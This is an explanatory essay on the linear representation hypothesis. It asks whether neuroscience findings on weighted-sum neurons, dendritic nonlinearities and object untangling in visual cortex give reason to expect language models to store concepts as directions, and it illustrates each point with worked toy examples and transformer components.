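# Whether neuroscience evidence should lead us to expect linear concepts in language models

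## What is a linear concept, and why would anyone look to the brain for evidence of one?

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that neural networks store concepts as directions in their internal activity. For example, a network that can tell French from English would have a direction for French, and moving the activity along that direction would make the network treat the text as more French, whatever the text is about. Researchers who study the insides of language models rely on this conjecture when they detect a concept with simple arithmetic on a model's activity, or change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to that activity. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

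Neuroscientists have often been able to tell what an animal sees, intends or expects from a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, and some people take this as a reason to expect linear concepts in language models. How good a reason it is depends a lot on what "linear" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Activity vectors and weighted sums

If a neuroscientist records a hundred neurons in one area of a monkey's brain and counts how often each fires within a tenth of a second, the hundred counts form the area's activity vector at that moment. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into word fragments called tokens and pass these through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which each layer reads from and adds to. This list is called the residual stream, and its contents after a given layer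 are the model's activity vector there. Each activity vector is a point in an activity space, which has one axis for each neuron or, in a model, each number in the list.

In the textbook picture, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, the strength of that connection, then adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. A unit in an artificial network does much the same, usually with a bent or smooth curve in place of the all-or-nothing threshold. A weighted sum with a threshold divides the space of possible input activity in two along a flat boundary.

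A linear readout occurs when a neuron or unit inside the system responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear decoder, called a linear probe in work on language models, is a weighted sum that a researcher fits to recorded activity to recover some variable. The arithmetic is the same, but the decoder sits outside the system, and there may be no neuron that computes the same sum.

### Four pictures

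*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses a set of four pictures: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. If one unit has activity +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and another has +1 for red and −1 for blue, then the red square sits at (1, 1), the blue square at (1, −1), the red circle at (−1, 1) and the blue circle at (−1, −1). These points are the corners of a square.

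If one unit is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and another is 1 for red and −1 for blue, a weighted sum recovers shape with weight 1 on the shape unit, weight 0 on the colour unit and a threshold of 0. Swapping the weights gives colour. But no choice of weights and threshold picks out "red square or blue circle". With weight *a* on shape, weight *b* on colour and threshold *t*, the red square must pass the threshold, so *a* + *b* > *t*, and so must the blue circle, so −*a* − *b* > *t*. Adding these gives 0 > 2*t*, so *t* must be negative. The blue square and the red circle must both fall below the threshold, so *a* − *b* < *t* and −*a* + *b* < *t*. Adding these gives 0 < 2*t*, so *t* must also be positive, which is a contradiction.

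Now suppose we add a third unit that responds only to red squares, with activity 1 for them and 0 for everything else. Four times this unit's activity, minus the activities of the shape and colour units, is 2 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the other two pictures, so a threshold of 1 separates the two pairs. The third unit only changes the format of information that the first two already carried, since shape and colour together determine the combination.

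### A concept can be decodable without having a direction

A cruder way to store the same pictures is to give each its own unit. In the order above, the red square becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), the blue square (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A linear decoder for "red" works perfectly on this code by adding the red-square unit to the red-circle unit. *Distributed Representations* (2023), by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, discusses a larger version of this code, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on coding in the brain. Olah points out that a probe would find "red" there even though it seems wrong to say that the code has a "red" feature.

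We can make that complaint precise by measuring the direction for shape twice. Square minus circle gives (1, 0, −1, 0) among the red pictures and (0, 1, 0, −1) among the blue ones. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which is 0 here because they are perpendicular. In the two-unit code, both subtractions give (2, 0), so the score is 1.

| How the system stores the pictures | Can a weighted sum recover shape? | Can it recover "red square or blue circle"? | Parallelism score for shape |
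|---|---|---|---|
| A shape unit and a colour unit | Yes | No | 1 |
| The same, plus a red-square unit | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
| One unit for each picture | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Shape is linearly decodable in all three codes, but it is a linear concept only in the code with a score of 1. A linear concept is one that the system stores as a direction, so that changing the concept moves the activity the same way whatever else is present. Yang and colleagues show that a score of 1 coincides with the formal definition in the language-model literature. They also show that the score largely determines whether a decoder fitted only to red pictures will work on blue ones, which neuroscientists measure as cross-condition generalization. With one unit per picture, a shape decoder fitted to the red pictures gives a total of 0 for every blue picture, so it cannot distinguish their shapes.

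The same gap appears in artificial vision. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that linear decoding succeeds for many concepts in modern models, but that this does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating them. So when a neuroscience paper reports that a linear decoder recovered some variable from a brain area, the result is compatible with every row of the table.

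### What it takes to be a direction

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper, gives the version of the linear representation hypothesis that most people now cite. It calls a representation linear if each feature (roughly, each concept) has its own direction, and if the activity when several features are present is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Olah, a co-author, later decided that this definition combined two separate ideas, that a feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he kept only the second, which requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's representation scales with its strength.

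Composition as addition requires that the activity for two concepts together equal the sum of the activities for each alone. Under intensity as scaling, more of a concept means a longer vector in the same direction, so a strong red moves the activity further along the same line than a faint red does. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives an example where scaling fails. If a unit's activity equals the cosine of an angle, doubling that activity gives the cosine of a different angle, not a stronger version of the same one, and if the doubled value falls outside the range −1 to 1, it corresponds to no angle at all.

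These conditions allow concepts with more than one dimension. For instance, researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Under Olah's 2024 note, such a ring would still count as linear if each point on it had its own ray, along which intensity grew outward from a common centre. Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but did not settle whether to require it.

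Storing concepts as directions does not guarantee that a linear decoder can recover them, so requiring linear recovery would be an additional condition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat the two as separate claims and prove that they require different numbers of units. If a layer stores a large number of concepts as directions and at most *k* are present at once, the number of units it needs grows roughly in proportion to *k* when any decoding method is allowed, but roughly with *k* squared when the decoder has to be linear.

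The direction that stores a concept can differ from the weights that recover it, which matters for interpreting brain data. Suppose the four pictures' positions are slanted so that going from circle to square still moves the activity along the first axis, but going from blue to red moves it equally along both axes. The red square is now at (2, 1), the blue square at (0, −1), the red circle at (0, 1) and the blue circle at (−2, −1). Shape still has a consistent direction, but a decoder that points along that direction uses only the first number, so it gives the blue square and the red circle the same total. Weights of 1 on the first number and −1 on the second do recover shape.

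*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a displacement and a set of decoder weights are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as a list of numbers, and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims. The paper also warns that cosines depend on the choice of coordinates. A parallelism score of exactly 1 stays at 1 however the axes are stretched or slanted, but a score of 0.89 can change. Comparing intermediate scores between a brain area and a model layer is therefore less reliable than it looks.

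### Whether the system uses the direction

A concept could have a clean direction that nothing downstream responds to. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation (whether the input produces activity from which a linear decoder can recover the concept) from its use (whether the system relies on that activity to produce its output). A probe can only provide evidence of formation. To show use, a researcher has to change the activity and check that the behaviour changes to match. This takes a few lines of code in a language model but is much harder in an animal, so a large share of the brain evidence concerns formation alone.

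Lee and colleagues also insist that any such claim name the model, the place in the model, the data and the concept. They recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues that shows why the concept must be named. It used linear probes on a network that had learned from records of games of Othello, a board game. Probes that tried to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes that tried to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's were right 99% of the time. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, so "black" has the same form as "red square or blue circle". Anyone who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

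### Some concepts or all of them

People also confuse "some concepts are linear" with "concepts are linear". *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that "some or many features used by neural networks" correspond to directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority do. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought that the evidence already supported the weak version well and that the strong version was probably untrue. Finding many linear concepts does little to establish the strong version, because researchers may be finding the cases that suit their methods and treating them as typical.

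The weak version, that some concepts are linear, is almost impossible to refute. As Lee and colleagues complain, a defender can always say that a failed case was never one of the "some". The strong version, that all concepts are linear, can be refuted by a few good counterexamples if "all" is meant literally, and there are some in language models. The remaining question is how likely a concept is to be linear in a given model when nobody has tested it there. Evidence from brains could have much bearing only on this form of the question.

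### Who reasons from brains to models

The plainest statement of the inference is in a blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), by a researcher who posts as Beren. It lists fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence that networks are close to linear inside. Most concern artificial networks. For example, people can merge two image models by averaging their weights, and can often delete a concept by erasing a few directions. But one item includes the claim that "linear methods work pretty tolerably well in neuroscience". Beren marked the post as speculative and gave a "completely uncalibrated" figure of 90% for how linear networks' features are.

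A reader added in the comments that linear decoding also recovers representations of other people's beliefs from single neurons in humans. Another called the whole list a non sequitur. Beren replied that the claim was about the features inside a network, not its overall input-output behaviour, which is obviously non-linear. Beren thought that if the hypothesis were mostly true, simple methods would give people a great deal of control over these systems, perhaps including internal lie detectors. Interest in the hypothesis comes in large part from this prospect of control.

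Elhage and colleagues base their case for linearity on how artificial networks are built, not on the brain. They say that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that a feature with its own direction is "linearly accessible", meaning that a unit in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas a non-linear format would generally take more layers and be inefficient. They do note that their ideas are closely related to population codes, the neuroscientists' term for information spread over many neurons, and discuss how the two sets of terms correspond. But anyone persuaded by their argument already has a reason to expect linear concepts in language models, so the question is how much brain data adds to it.

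Yang and colleagues apply a single theory to language models and the macaque visual system. They take the word "abstraction" from neuroscience, where a concept is abstract if its direction stays aligned across contexts.

Beren's one line doesn't explain the inference, which could be made in three ways. The readout argument starts from the neuron: if each neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, information has to reach it in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and the same should hold for the units of a language model. The untangling argument comes from visual cortex, where successive areas appear to reformat an image until a linear decoder can tell one object from another. The generalization argument rests on recordings from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, in which a decoder fitted in one context often still works in another. This last argument comes closest to being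 about directions, while the other two are mostly about decoding.

There are several objections to using the brain as evidence about language models. Some brain codes may be impossible to read with a weighted sum. Neuroscientists try linear tools first, so they may mostly report what those tools can find. Beren also raised this worry, as the way the whole idea could fail. Brains also learn by different rules and for different purposes than language models do, with noisier components and a different architecture. Finally, researchers can now test a language model directly, concept by concept, so the brain evidence may add little even if every recording is sound.

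## Does reading by weighted sums force information into linear form?

The readout argument runs as follows:

1. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs.
2. So the activity of one brain area can steer a neuron in the next, in a single step, only through a weighted sum.
3. Information that no weighted sum can extract is useless to that neuron, so the earlier area should come to supply information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

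The same steps apply to a language model, with units in place of neurons and layers in place of brain areas. In the example of the four pictures, no weighted sum of the shape and colour units separates the red square and the blue circle from the other two. If an animal had to group those two together, some neuron in between would have to respond to a combination of shape and colour, as the red-square unit did.

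The argument can't cover every concept. There are 16 ways to sort the four pictures into a yes group and a no group, and a weighted sum of the shape and colour units can make 14 of them. With four yes/no properties and one unit for each, there are 65,536 ways to sort the possible pictures, and a weighted sum can make only 1,882. A code with one unit for every combination of properties would allow all of them, but the number of units would double with each new property. So the argument applies at most to distinctions that something downstream needs.

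*Toy Models of Superposition* gives another reason to expect linear form, based on the sending layer. A unit that compares its input with a fixed pattern of weights responds more strongly the better the match. A layer of such units therefore naturally produces features as directions, with longer vectors for better matches.

### How well neurons fit the premise

The model of a neuron as a unit that sums its inputs and fires goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Real neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, has thousands of synapses (connections) spread over its dendrites. If dendrites only conducted voltage, like leaky cables, the cell body would receive something close to a weighted sum of these inputs. But dendrites also contain channels that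 respond to the local voltage. The NMDA receptor, for example, passes more current when its stretch of dendrite is already active, so a few neighbouring synapses can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found that dendrites in slices of human cortex produced calcium spikes that were largest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold, and smaller when it was stronger. Ordinary spikes are all-or-nothing. Suppose one bundle of inputs is active for squares and another for red things, and either bundle alone is enough to set off a calcium spike. The blue square and the red circle each activate one bundle, so each sets off a spike. The red square activates both, which makes the stimulus too strong for a large spike, and the blue circle activates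 neither. The dendrite would then be computing exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so it would separate the blue square and red circle from the other two pictures.

Gidon et al. recorded the calcium spikes but obtained the exclusive-or result from a computer model of the cell constrained by those recordings. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes one dendritic region in that model as responding to either input but not both, and the cell body as firing whenever one or more of its dendritic inputs reaches threshold. Matthew Larkum, the senior author of the 2020 paper, said in a news item from ECN, a Berlin neuroscience centre, that information was missing on how these dendrites work when the whole brain is active.

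More recent simulations suggest that the effect depends on timing. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated three human cell shapes with the same equation for the calcium current as Gidon et al. When the synapses fired at random, independent times, the cell body spiked when either group was active alone but not when both were. The strong combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage, where it could produce only small calcium spikes. Spreading the synapses out or clustering them made little difference, but the effect collapsed when they all fired at once.

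### How deep is one neuron?

Exclusive-or is only one function, so Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) wanted a more general measure of how far a cortical cell is from a weighted sum. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, they trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. The networks received the same input spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, its voltage and whether it fired.

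They first tested the method on a textbook neuron that sums its inputs, leaks and fires at a threshold, and a network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate it. The detailed cell required seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell about as well. Even one branch with nine NMDA synapses required four hidden units, one of which responded when the synapses fired in order from the far end of the branch towards the cell body. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports a depth of five to eight layers for the whole cell.

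Beniaguev and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, although people often cite it as "a neuron is a deep network". A smaller network that their training did not find might do as well, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes one. It matches the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with around 10 million in the earlier network. The smaller network has one hidden layer and a set of memory units whose contents fade over tens of milliseconds, so the earlier network probably used much of its depth to keep track of time.

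The smaller network still wasn't a weighted sum, and its accuracy dropped significantly when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer. Their most compact version adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, then combines the totals non-linearly. It worked well with 45 stretches, but did worse when they ignored which synapses were neighbours. On this evidence, the weighted sum in the readout argument may fairly describe a stretch of dendrite, while the whole neuron may be closer to a small network that reads several dozen weighted sums at once.

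### Does it matter in a working brain?

*Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues, 2018) gives the best evidence for the simpler picture. It uses a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from mouse visual cortex, with inputs tuned so that the dendrites behave like those recorded in living mice. A single weighted sum of the input spikes, in which each spike's effect fades over time, explained about 90% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. Replacing it with a six-layer hierarchy of 23 non-linear subunits raised this only to 91.5%. The weighted sum also explained 95% of the variance for a simulated cerebellar granule cell and more than 90% for a simulated hippocampal pyramidal cell.

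They also showed why slice experiments can mislead. When they activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, as experimenters do in slices, cells with a larger share of NMDA current looked much more non-linear. Under lifelike input from more than 800 synapses, the difference almost disappeared. The voltage-dependent channels still affected the cells, but mostly by changing the weights, making the effects of excitatory inputs larger and longer-lasting.

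This is hard to compare directly with the imitation experiments, because Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted voltage in a cell whose spiking they had switched off, while Beniaguev and colleagues also had to predict the spikes. The extra subunits helped with the largest voltage swings, which are the ones likely to make a cell fire, so the 1.5 points may matter more than they appear to. The 90% of variance is also an average over typical input, and a cell could reach that average while still responding non-linearly to the few input combinations that matter for some task.

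Measurements from living animals don't settle the question either. In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) imaged the voltage in dendritic spines, the tiny bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, in mostly anaesthetised mice while measuring the cell body's voltage with a pipette. When the cell body was at rest, 80.1% of spine events caused little or no voltage change in it. Spine events averaged about 23 millivolts and the change at the cell body averaged 0.6, whereas a passive-cable calculation predicted 2.7. Stimulating many inputs together changed the cell body's voltage by about 13 millivolts.

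Cornejo and colleagues accept that their data do not exclude plain addition, although the neuron seems to ignore single inputs and respond only to inputs that arrive together, which a weighted sum would not do. In the experiment that best isolated individual inputs, each one changed the voltage at the cell body by 0.28 millivolts on average, and about fifty inputs of that size would add up to 14 millivolts.

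A cortical neuron under normal conditions is probably close to a weighted sum, with non-linear additions, and nobody has measured well how much those additions matter during behaviour. The readout argument's premise is therefore only roughly true of brains. If a dendrite can pick out the odd pair by itself, the area before it does not have to supply a red-square signal.

### What a transformer reads

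Engineers build the premise into a language model's architecture, so nobody has to infer it from recordings. Each component of a standard transformer starts by multiplying *x*, the residual stream at one token, by a matrix, and each number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*.

| Component | Linear read | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | *q* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*x* | The model multiplies it with the keys of this token and earlier ones to get attention scores |
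| Attention key | *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*x* | It meets the queries of this token and later ones |
| Attention value | *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x* | The model averages the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores, and adds the result to the stream |
| Feed-forward block | *W*<sub>in</sub>*x* + *b* | Each number passes through a bent curve, and a second matrix writes the results back to the stream |
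| Final map to words | *W*<sub>U</sub>*x* | Each possible next token gets a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities |

The constraint is tightest at the final map. Whether the model prefers "red" to "blue" as the next word depends on the difference between two weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. So by the last layer, any distinction that decides between two next words has to be available along a direction. This applies only to the choice of the next word. A model may need to keep track of the speaker's mood or a paragraph's topic for many layers without having to represent either along a direction.

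The premise that information is read by weighted sums holds for transformers by construction. It would hold even if every neuron in the brain computed exclusive-or in its dendrites, so evidence from neuroscience can't make it more certain.

### Where the reads stop being linear

Even in transformers, attention can respond to information that is not in linear form. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it is the product of two linear reads. Suppose a head's query reads shape (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and its key reads colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue). When a token's query is compared with its own key, the score is shape times colour, which is 1 for a red square or a blue circle and −1 for a blue square or a red circle. If the only other token available has a score of 0, softmax gives the shape's token 73% of the attention in the first two cases and 27% in the other two.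 If the two tokens also have different values, the head's output will differ between these pairs of cases, a distinction that no weighted sum of its input could make.

Many recent models have a similar multiplication in the feed-forward block, where one linear read of *x* passes through a nonlinear function and then multiplies another linear read. With Swish, a common choice of function, two such units can compute shape times colour exactly.

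The other complication is layer normalization, which rescales the activity vector before each read. A common version divides the vector by its length, up to a fixed factor. Suppose the part of the vector along a concept's direction has length 8 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 6. The total length is 10, so after rescaling, a read along the concept's direction gives 0.8. If the rest grows to 15, the total length is 17 and the read drops to about 0.47, though the concept's part hasn't changed. Rescaling multiplies any two weighted sums by the same positive number, which keeps their ranking but makes their size depend on everything else in the vector. Normalization is therefore a smaller problem for the readout argument than attention is. It mostly undermines the idea that a unit can read a concept's intensity directly.

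### One layer can undo a non-linear code

The main weakness of the argument lies in its last step, from how units read to how information has to be stored. A feed-forward block applies a bent curve between its two matrices, and one of the simplest curves is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Let *a* be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, and *b* be 1 for red and 0 for blue. Then ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2·ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*:

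| Picture | *a* | *b* | ReLU(*a* + *b*) | ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first matrix computes the two sums, ReLU sets any negative sum to zero, and the second matrix combines the results with weights of 1 and −2 and can write the output into the residual stream along its own direction. From the next layer on, any unit can pick out the odd pair with one weighted sum. Before this block, no weighted sum could extract this information from the stream, but the model could still use it, using two units and one layer.

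Both units in this calculation read linearly, but they read how many of the two properties, squareness and redness, the picture has. The premise guarantees that units respond to directions, but it doesn't guarantee that those directions match the concepts a person would list. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that a network can store information non-linearly and retrieve it over several layers, and adds that even such cases "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". The Othello network is an example, but anyone free to choose the concepts after looking inside a network will nearly always find some that are linear.

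### Readable is weaker than linear

Even when the next layer picks out a concept in a single step, the readout argument establishes something weaker than a linear concept. How much weaker depends on how well the next layer has to read the concept. A unit with a threshold only needs a flat boundary that separates the positive examples from the rest. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls this a weak linear representation and points out that a network can't always use such a feature easily.

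To see why, suppose the weighted sum for "square" ranges from 0.1 to 50 for squares and is below 0 for circles, and the sum for "red" behaves the same way. A unit that should respond only to red squares adds the two. A vivid blue square might give 50 − 10 = 40, while a faint red square gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so no threshold on the total can separate red squares from everything else. The paper's stricter definition requires a weighted sum plus a constant to recover the feature's value to within a small error, ε, on every input. If each sum is within ε of 1 when its feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent, the total is at least 2 − 2ε for red squares and at most 1 + 2ε for everything else, so a threshold of 1.5 works whenever ε is below a quarter. Features that meet this definition can therefore be used in the next computation.

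A system that computes in many steps has a reason to prefer the stricter kind. But the code with one unit per picture meets its definition with no error, even though its parallelism score for shape is 0. Accurate reading guarantees only that changing a circle into a square adds the same amount to one weighted sum, whatever the colour. The rest of the activity can change differently for each colour. The readout argument is therefore mostly an argument for linear decodability, which *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls a poor guide to what neural activity represents.

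### What remains is a matter of cost

The argument is still partly right as a claim about efficiency. If fifty later units depend on whether a picture belongs to the odd pair, giving each its own pair of ReLU units is wasteful, because one pair could compute the answer once and write it into the stream for all of them. So variables that many later components use should tend to end up in linear form. There is much less reason to expect this of a variable that only one block uses, just before it affects the output, or of anything the model carries along for a later layer to convert.

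However, linear reading takes more units than other methods when many concepts share a layer, which favours non-linear form. It is unclear how strong the pressure towards linear form is. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers only an "intuition" that non-linear codes are generally inefficient for neural networks, and there is some evidence that monkeys use certain visual signals non-linearly.

Studies of the brain can show whether a system with roughly linear readers actually reformats its information to suit them. We don't need neuroscience to tell us whether a transformer reads linearly, because that is obvious from its design. Neuroscientists have looked for this reformatting most thoroughly in visual cortex.

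## Does the untangling of objects in visual cortex predict linear concepts in language models?

If visual cortex untangles objects in stages, a language model might do the same with concepts, since it also works in stages. DiCarlo and Cox describe the neuroscience in *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007).

Each glimpse of a face produces one activity vector across roughly a million ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. If the face turns, moves closer or falls into shadow, the vector changes. All the vectors that one face could produce form a curved surface in activity space, called the face's manifold. DiCarlo and Cox compare the manifolds of two faces in the retina to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so the retina's activity is enough to identify the face, but no flat boundary separates the two manifolds.

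A ring of four light sensors gives a small example of the problem. Suppose object A lights two neighbouring sensors, object B lights two opposite ones, and either can appear at any position on the ring. A has four possible images and B has two. Each object lights every sensor in half of its images, so their average images are identical. A weighted sum of the sensors therefore can't be higher for every image of A than for every image of B, because it would also have to be higher for A's average image than for B's. If we add four units, one for each neighbouring pair, that respond only when both sensors in the pair are lit, every image of A activates exactly one of them and no image of B activates any. Adding up the four units then separates the objects.

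### What the cortex does to an object's image

In primates, this untangling happens along the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo and Cox's main evidence was an experiment by Hung, Kreiman, Poggio and DiCarlo, in which linear decoders told object categories apart from the firing of about 200 IT neurons, even though the objects varied in position and size. Non-linear decoders did little better. The same linear decoders failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size.

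The well-known pictures of tangled manifolds in V1 and flat ones in IT also come from simulations. For IT, DiCarlo and Cox gave 500 model neurons the kind of tuning recorded from real ones. Each preferred one of two faces and tolerated limited changes in pose, size and position. The simulation shows that neurons like these would produce flat, separable manifolds, but not how the brain computes such responses from an image, which DiCarlo and Cox said nobody yet knew.

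DiCarlo and Cox also think IT flattens the manifolds and lines them up, so that one weighted sum of the activity gives a face's identity and another gives its pose, whoever the face belongs to. If turning the head moves the activity in the same direction for Joe as for Sam, then pose is a linear concept. Collapsing each manifold to a point, so that a neuron responds to Joe in the same way whatever his pose, would also make objects separable, but it would lose the pose. In 2007 the claim that IT flattens and aligns the manifolds rested on the simulation and on the observation that real IT neurons are not fully tolerant of changes in position and size.

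### Sixty-four tests and 944 readouts

Many populations of neurons can support object recognition to some degree. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, therefore tested the idea much more strictly, by checking whether a readout would do well and poorly on the same tasks as people.

Majaj and colleagues made 5,760 grey-scale images from 64 three-dimensional models: eight examples each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each object appeared on a random natural background that gave almost no clue to its identity. The images had three levels of difficulty, depending on how much the object's position, size and pose varied. The 104 participants saw an image for a tenth of a second and picked one of eight answers. Some named the category, and others said which of eight cars or eight faces they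 had seen. The researchers dropped eight of the resulting 72 tests because, at the highest level of variation, people did no better than guessing at telling faces apart.

They scored each test with d′, a measure of accuracy that corrects for bias towards one answer. A d′ of 0 is chance, 2 corresponds to 84% correct on a two-way choice, and 5 to 99.4%. People averaged 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for individual cars and 0.50 for individual faces. An individual's 64 scores typically had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the whole group's, so the pattern varied little from person to person.

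The recordings came from two macaques with electrode arrays implanted in V4 and IT. The animals only had to look at a dot while images flashed on the screen, and each image appeared at least 28 times. Majaj and colleagues kept the 128 V4 sites and 168 IT sites that responded most strongly to images. Most of these sites recorded from several neurons at once.

They then compared 944 hypotheses about how later neurons might read this activity. Each one specified an area, a number of sites, a time window and a type of decoder. For each hypothesis, they fitted the decoder to some images, tested it on others, and compared its 64 scores with the human scores.

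| What the decoder read | How well it matched the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Average firing rates across IT, 70–170 milliseconds after the image appeared | Statistically indistinguishable from an individual person, given about 100 sites or more |
| The same IT spikes, split into windows as short as 10 milliseconds | No measurable change |
| IT activity with the sites' shared trial-to-trial fluctuations kept, or scrambled | No difference |
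| Face-selective IT sites for face tests, other IT sites for the rest | No improvement |
| Firing rates in V4 | Failed with every time window, decoder and number of sites tried |
| Simulated V1 cells, raw pixels, or the features of several computer-vision programs | Failed |

Decoders reading V4 did worse than people when the objects varied a lot, but better than people on some tests where they varied little. Adding recording sites raised all the scores but didn't bring their pattern closer to the human one. Majaj and colleagues also checked whether the mismatch arose because each V4 neuron responds to only a small part of the image. On 32 tests with every object at the centre of gaze, the correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4. So V4 carried plenty of information about the objects, but in a format that made different tasks easy for a decoder than for people.

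They estimated that a weighted sum of about 60,000 single IT neurons would match both people's accuracy and their pattern of successes from a single presentation of each image. This is a large extrapolation from 168 sites, although 60,000 is a small fraction of the roughly 10 million neurons that project out of IT.

The study shows that a linear readout of IT is enough to explain human performance on these tests. It can't show that a non-linear readout would do worse, because all the decoders applied a threshold to either a weighted sum or a single site. The behaviour came from people and the neural recordings from monkeys that were not trying to recognise anything, so the data don't show that monkeys use these signals. Majaj and colleagues also matched average accuracy on each test rather than errors on individual images, and left out occluded and crowded objects.

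The decoders also worked for boats, cars and planes, which monkeys rarely see. Majaj and colleagues infer that IT supplies general-purpose shape features that an animal can use to learn new categories. If so, the cortex makes more information linearly decodable than the animal has so far needed. This favours the idea that untangling produces many linear variables, not only a few trained ones.

### A single threshold can untangle

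V1, the first cortical stage of vision, already does some untangling, although of a simpler variable than object identity. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* (Gáspár, Polack and colleagues, 2019) examines how well a linear decoder can recover the orientation of a striped pattern. V1's simple cells respond to stripes of a particular orientation, but their responses also depend on phase, meaning where the light and dark stripes fall.

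The voltage of a cell that prefers vertical stripes might rise by 1 when the light stripes fall in the right place, drop by 1 when the pattern shifts by half a cycle, and stay at 0 for horizontal stripes. A partner cell prefers the opposite phase, so the two voltages are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for vertical stripes and (0, 0) for horizontal ones. The two vertical cases average to (0, 0), so no weighted sum of the voltages can tell vertical from horizontal. But a cell fires only when its voltage passes a threshold. With a threshold at 0, the firing rates are (1, 0) or (0, 1) for vertical stripes and still (0, 0) for horizontal ones, so adding the two rates separates the orientations.

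Gáspár and colleagues found the same thing in a model of 500 simple cells with realistic noise. A linear decoder of the voltages identified which of ten orientations was shown about 87% of the time when the phase was fixed, but performed at chance (10%) when the phase varied. Decoding from firing rates worked far better when the threshold was about 3 millivolts above the average voltage. Raising the threshold always reduced the accuracy of an ideal decoder, which shows that it destroyed information, so the improvement came entirely from a change in the format of the information. In recordings from awake mice, the thresholds of V1 cells were close to the value that worked best for linear decoding in the model.

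The feed-forward blocks of a language model apply nonlinear functions, which Gáspár and colleagues found sufficient for untangling. But the example also shows that a network can untangle a variable without giving it a consistent direction. Before the threshold, changing horizontal stripes to vertical ones moves the activity by (1, −1) at one phase and (−1, 1) at the other, for a parallelism score of −1. After the threshold, orientation is perfectly decodable, but the two movements are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the score is 0.

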